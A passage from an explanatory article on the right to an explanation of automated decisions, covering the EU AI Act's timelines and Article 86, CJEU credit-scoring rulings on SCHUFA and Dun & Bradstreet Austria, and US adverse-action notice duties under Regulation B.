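| Deadline for high-risk systems already in use by public authorities | August 2, 2030 |
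| Right to an explanation | August 2, 2026, but with the doubt described below |

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting the new oversight requirements.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 lets a person ask whoever used a listed high-risk system to explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The 2026 amendments did not postpone it, so it appears to have applied since August. But the rules that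 define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right before then.

### The EU court's rulings on credit scoring

In lending, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protects people, with some exceptions, from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on every score, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that option in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

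This test depends on how people use a score, not on what its seller calls it. If a European business made its staff follow a credit score as closely as UnitedHealth's managers made theirs follow nH Predict, the score would probably count as the decision.

A second case concerned what a person is entitled to know about an automated rejection. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the formula and the values assigned to her. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that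 she could understand which of her data it had used and how, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough.

The court suggested that a firm could show how far different data would have changed the result. A firm can do this even with a model that nobody can follow, because it resembles altering a case and resubmitting it. Describing the principles such a model "actually applied" can be harder. The ruling also restricts secrecy by requiring a firm that claims a trade secret to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

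Courts and regulators are applying these principles. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court in Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained one rejected borrower's score. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, Hamburg's data protection authority imposed a substantial fine for poor transparency about automated rejections.

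### Reasons for credit denials in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit denials long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it denies credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

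The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the official commentary's example, if "age of automobile" was a main reason for a denial, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on that guidance.

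A lender whose model is opaque has to estimate which factors mattered most in a denial. Different statistical methods can select different factors for the same denial, so a notice may give a specific reason that was not the main one. Even an accurate notice helps the applicant more than the overseer. An applicant who learns that their car's age counted against them can correct a mistaken date, but the lender still has to find out whether people with old cars are worse borrowers, using repayment records and a sample of the applicants it rejected.
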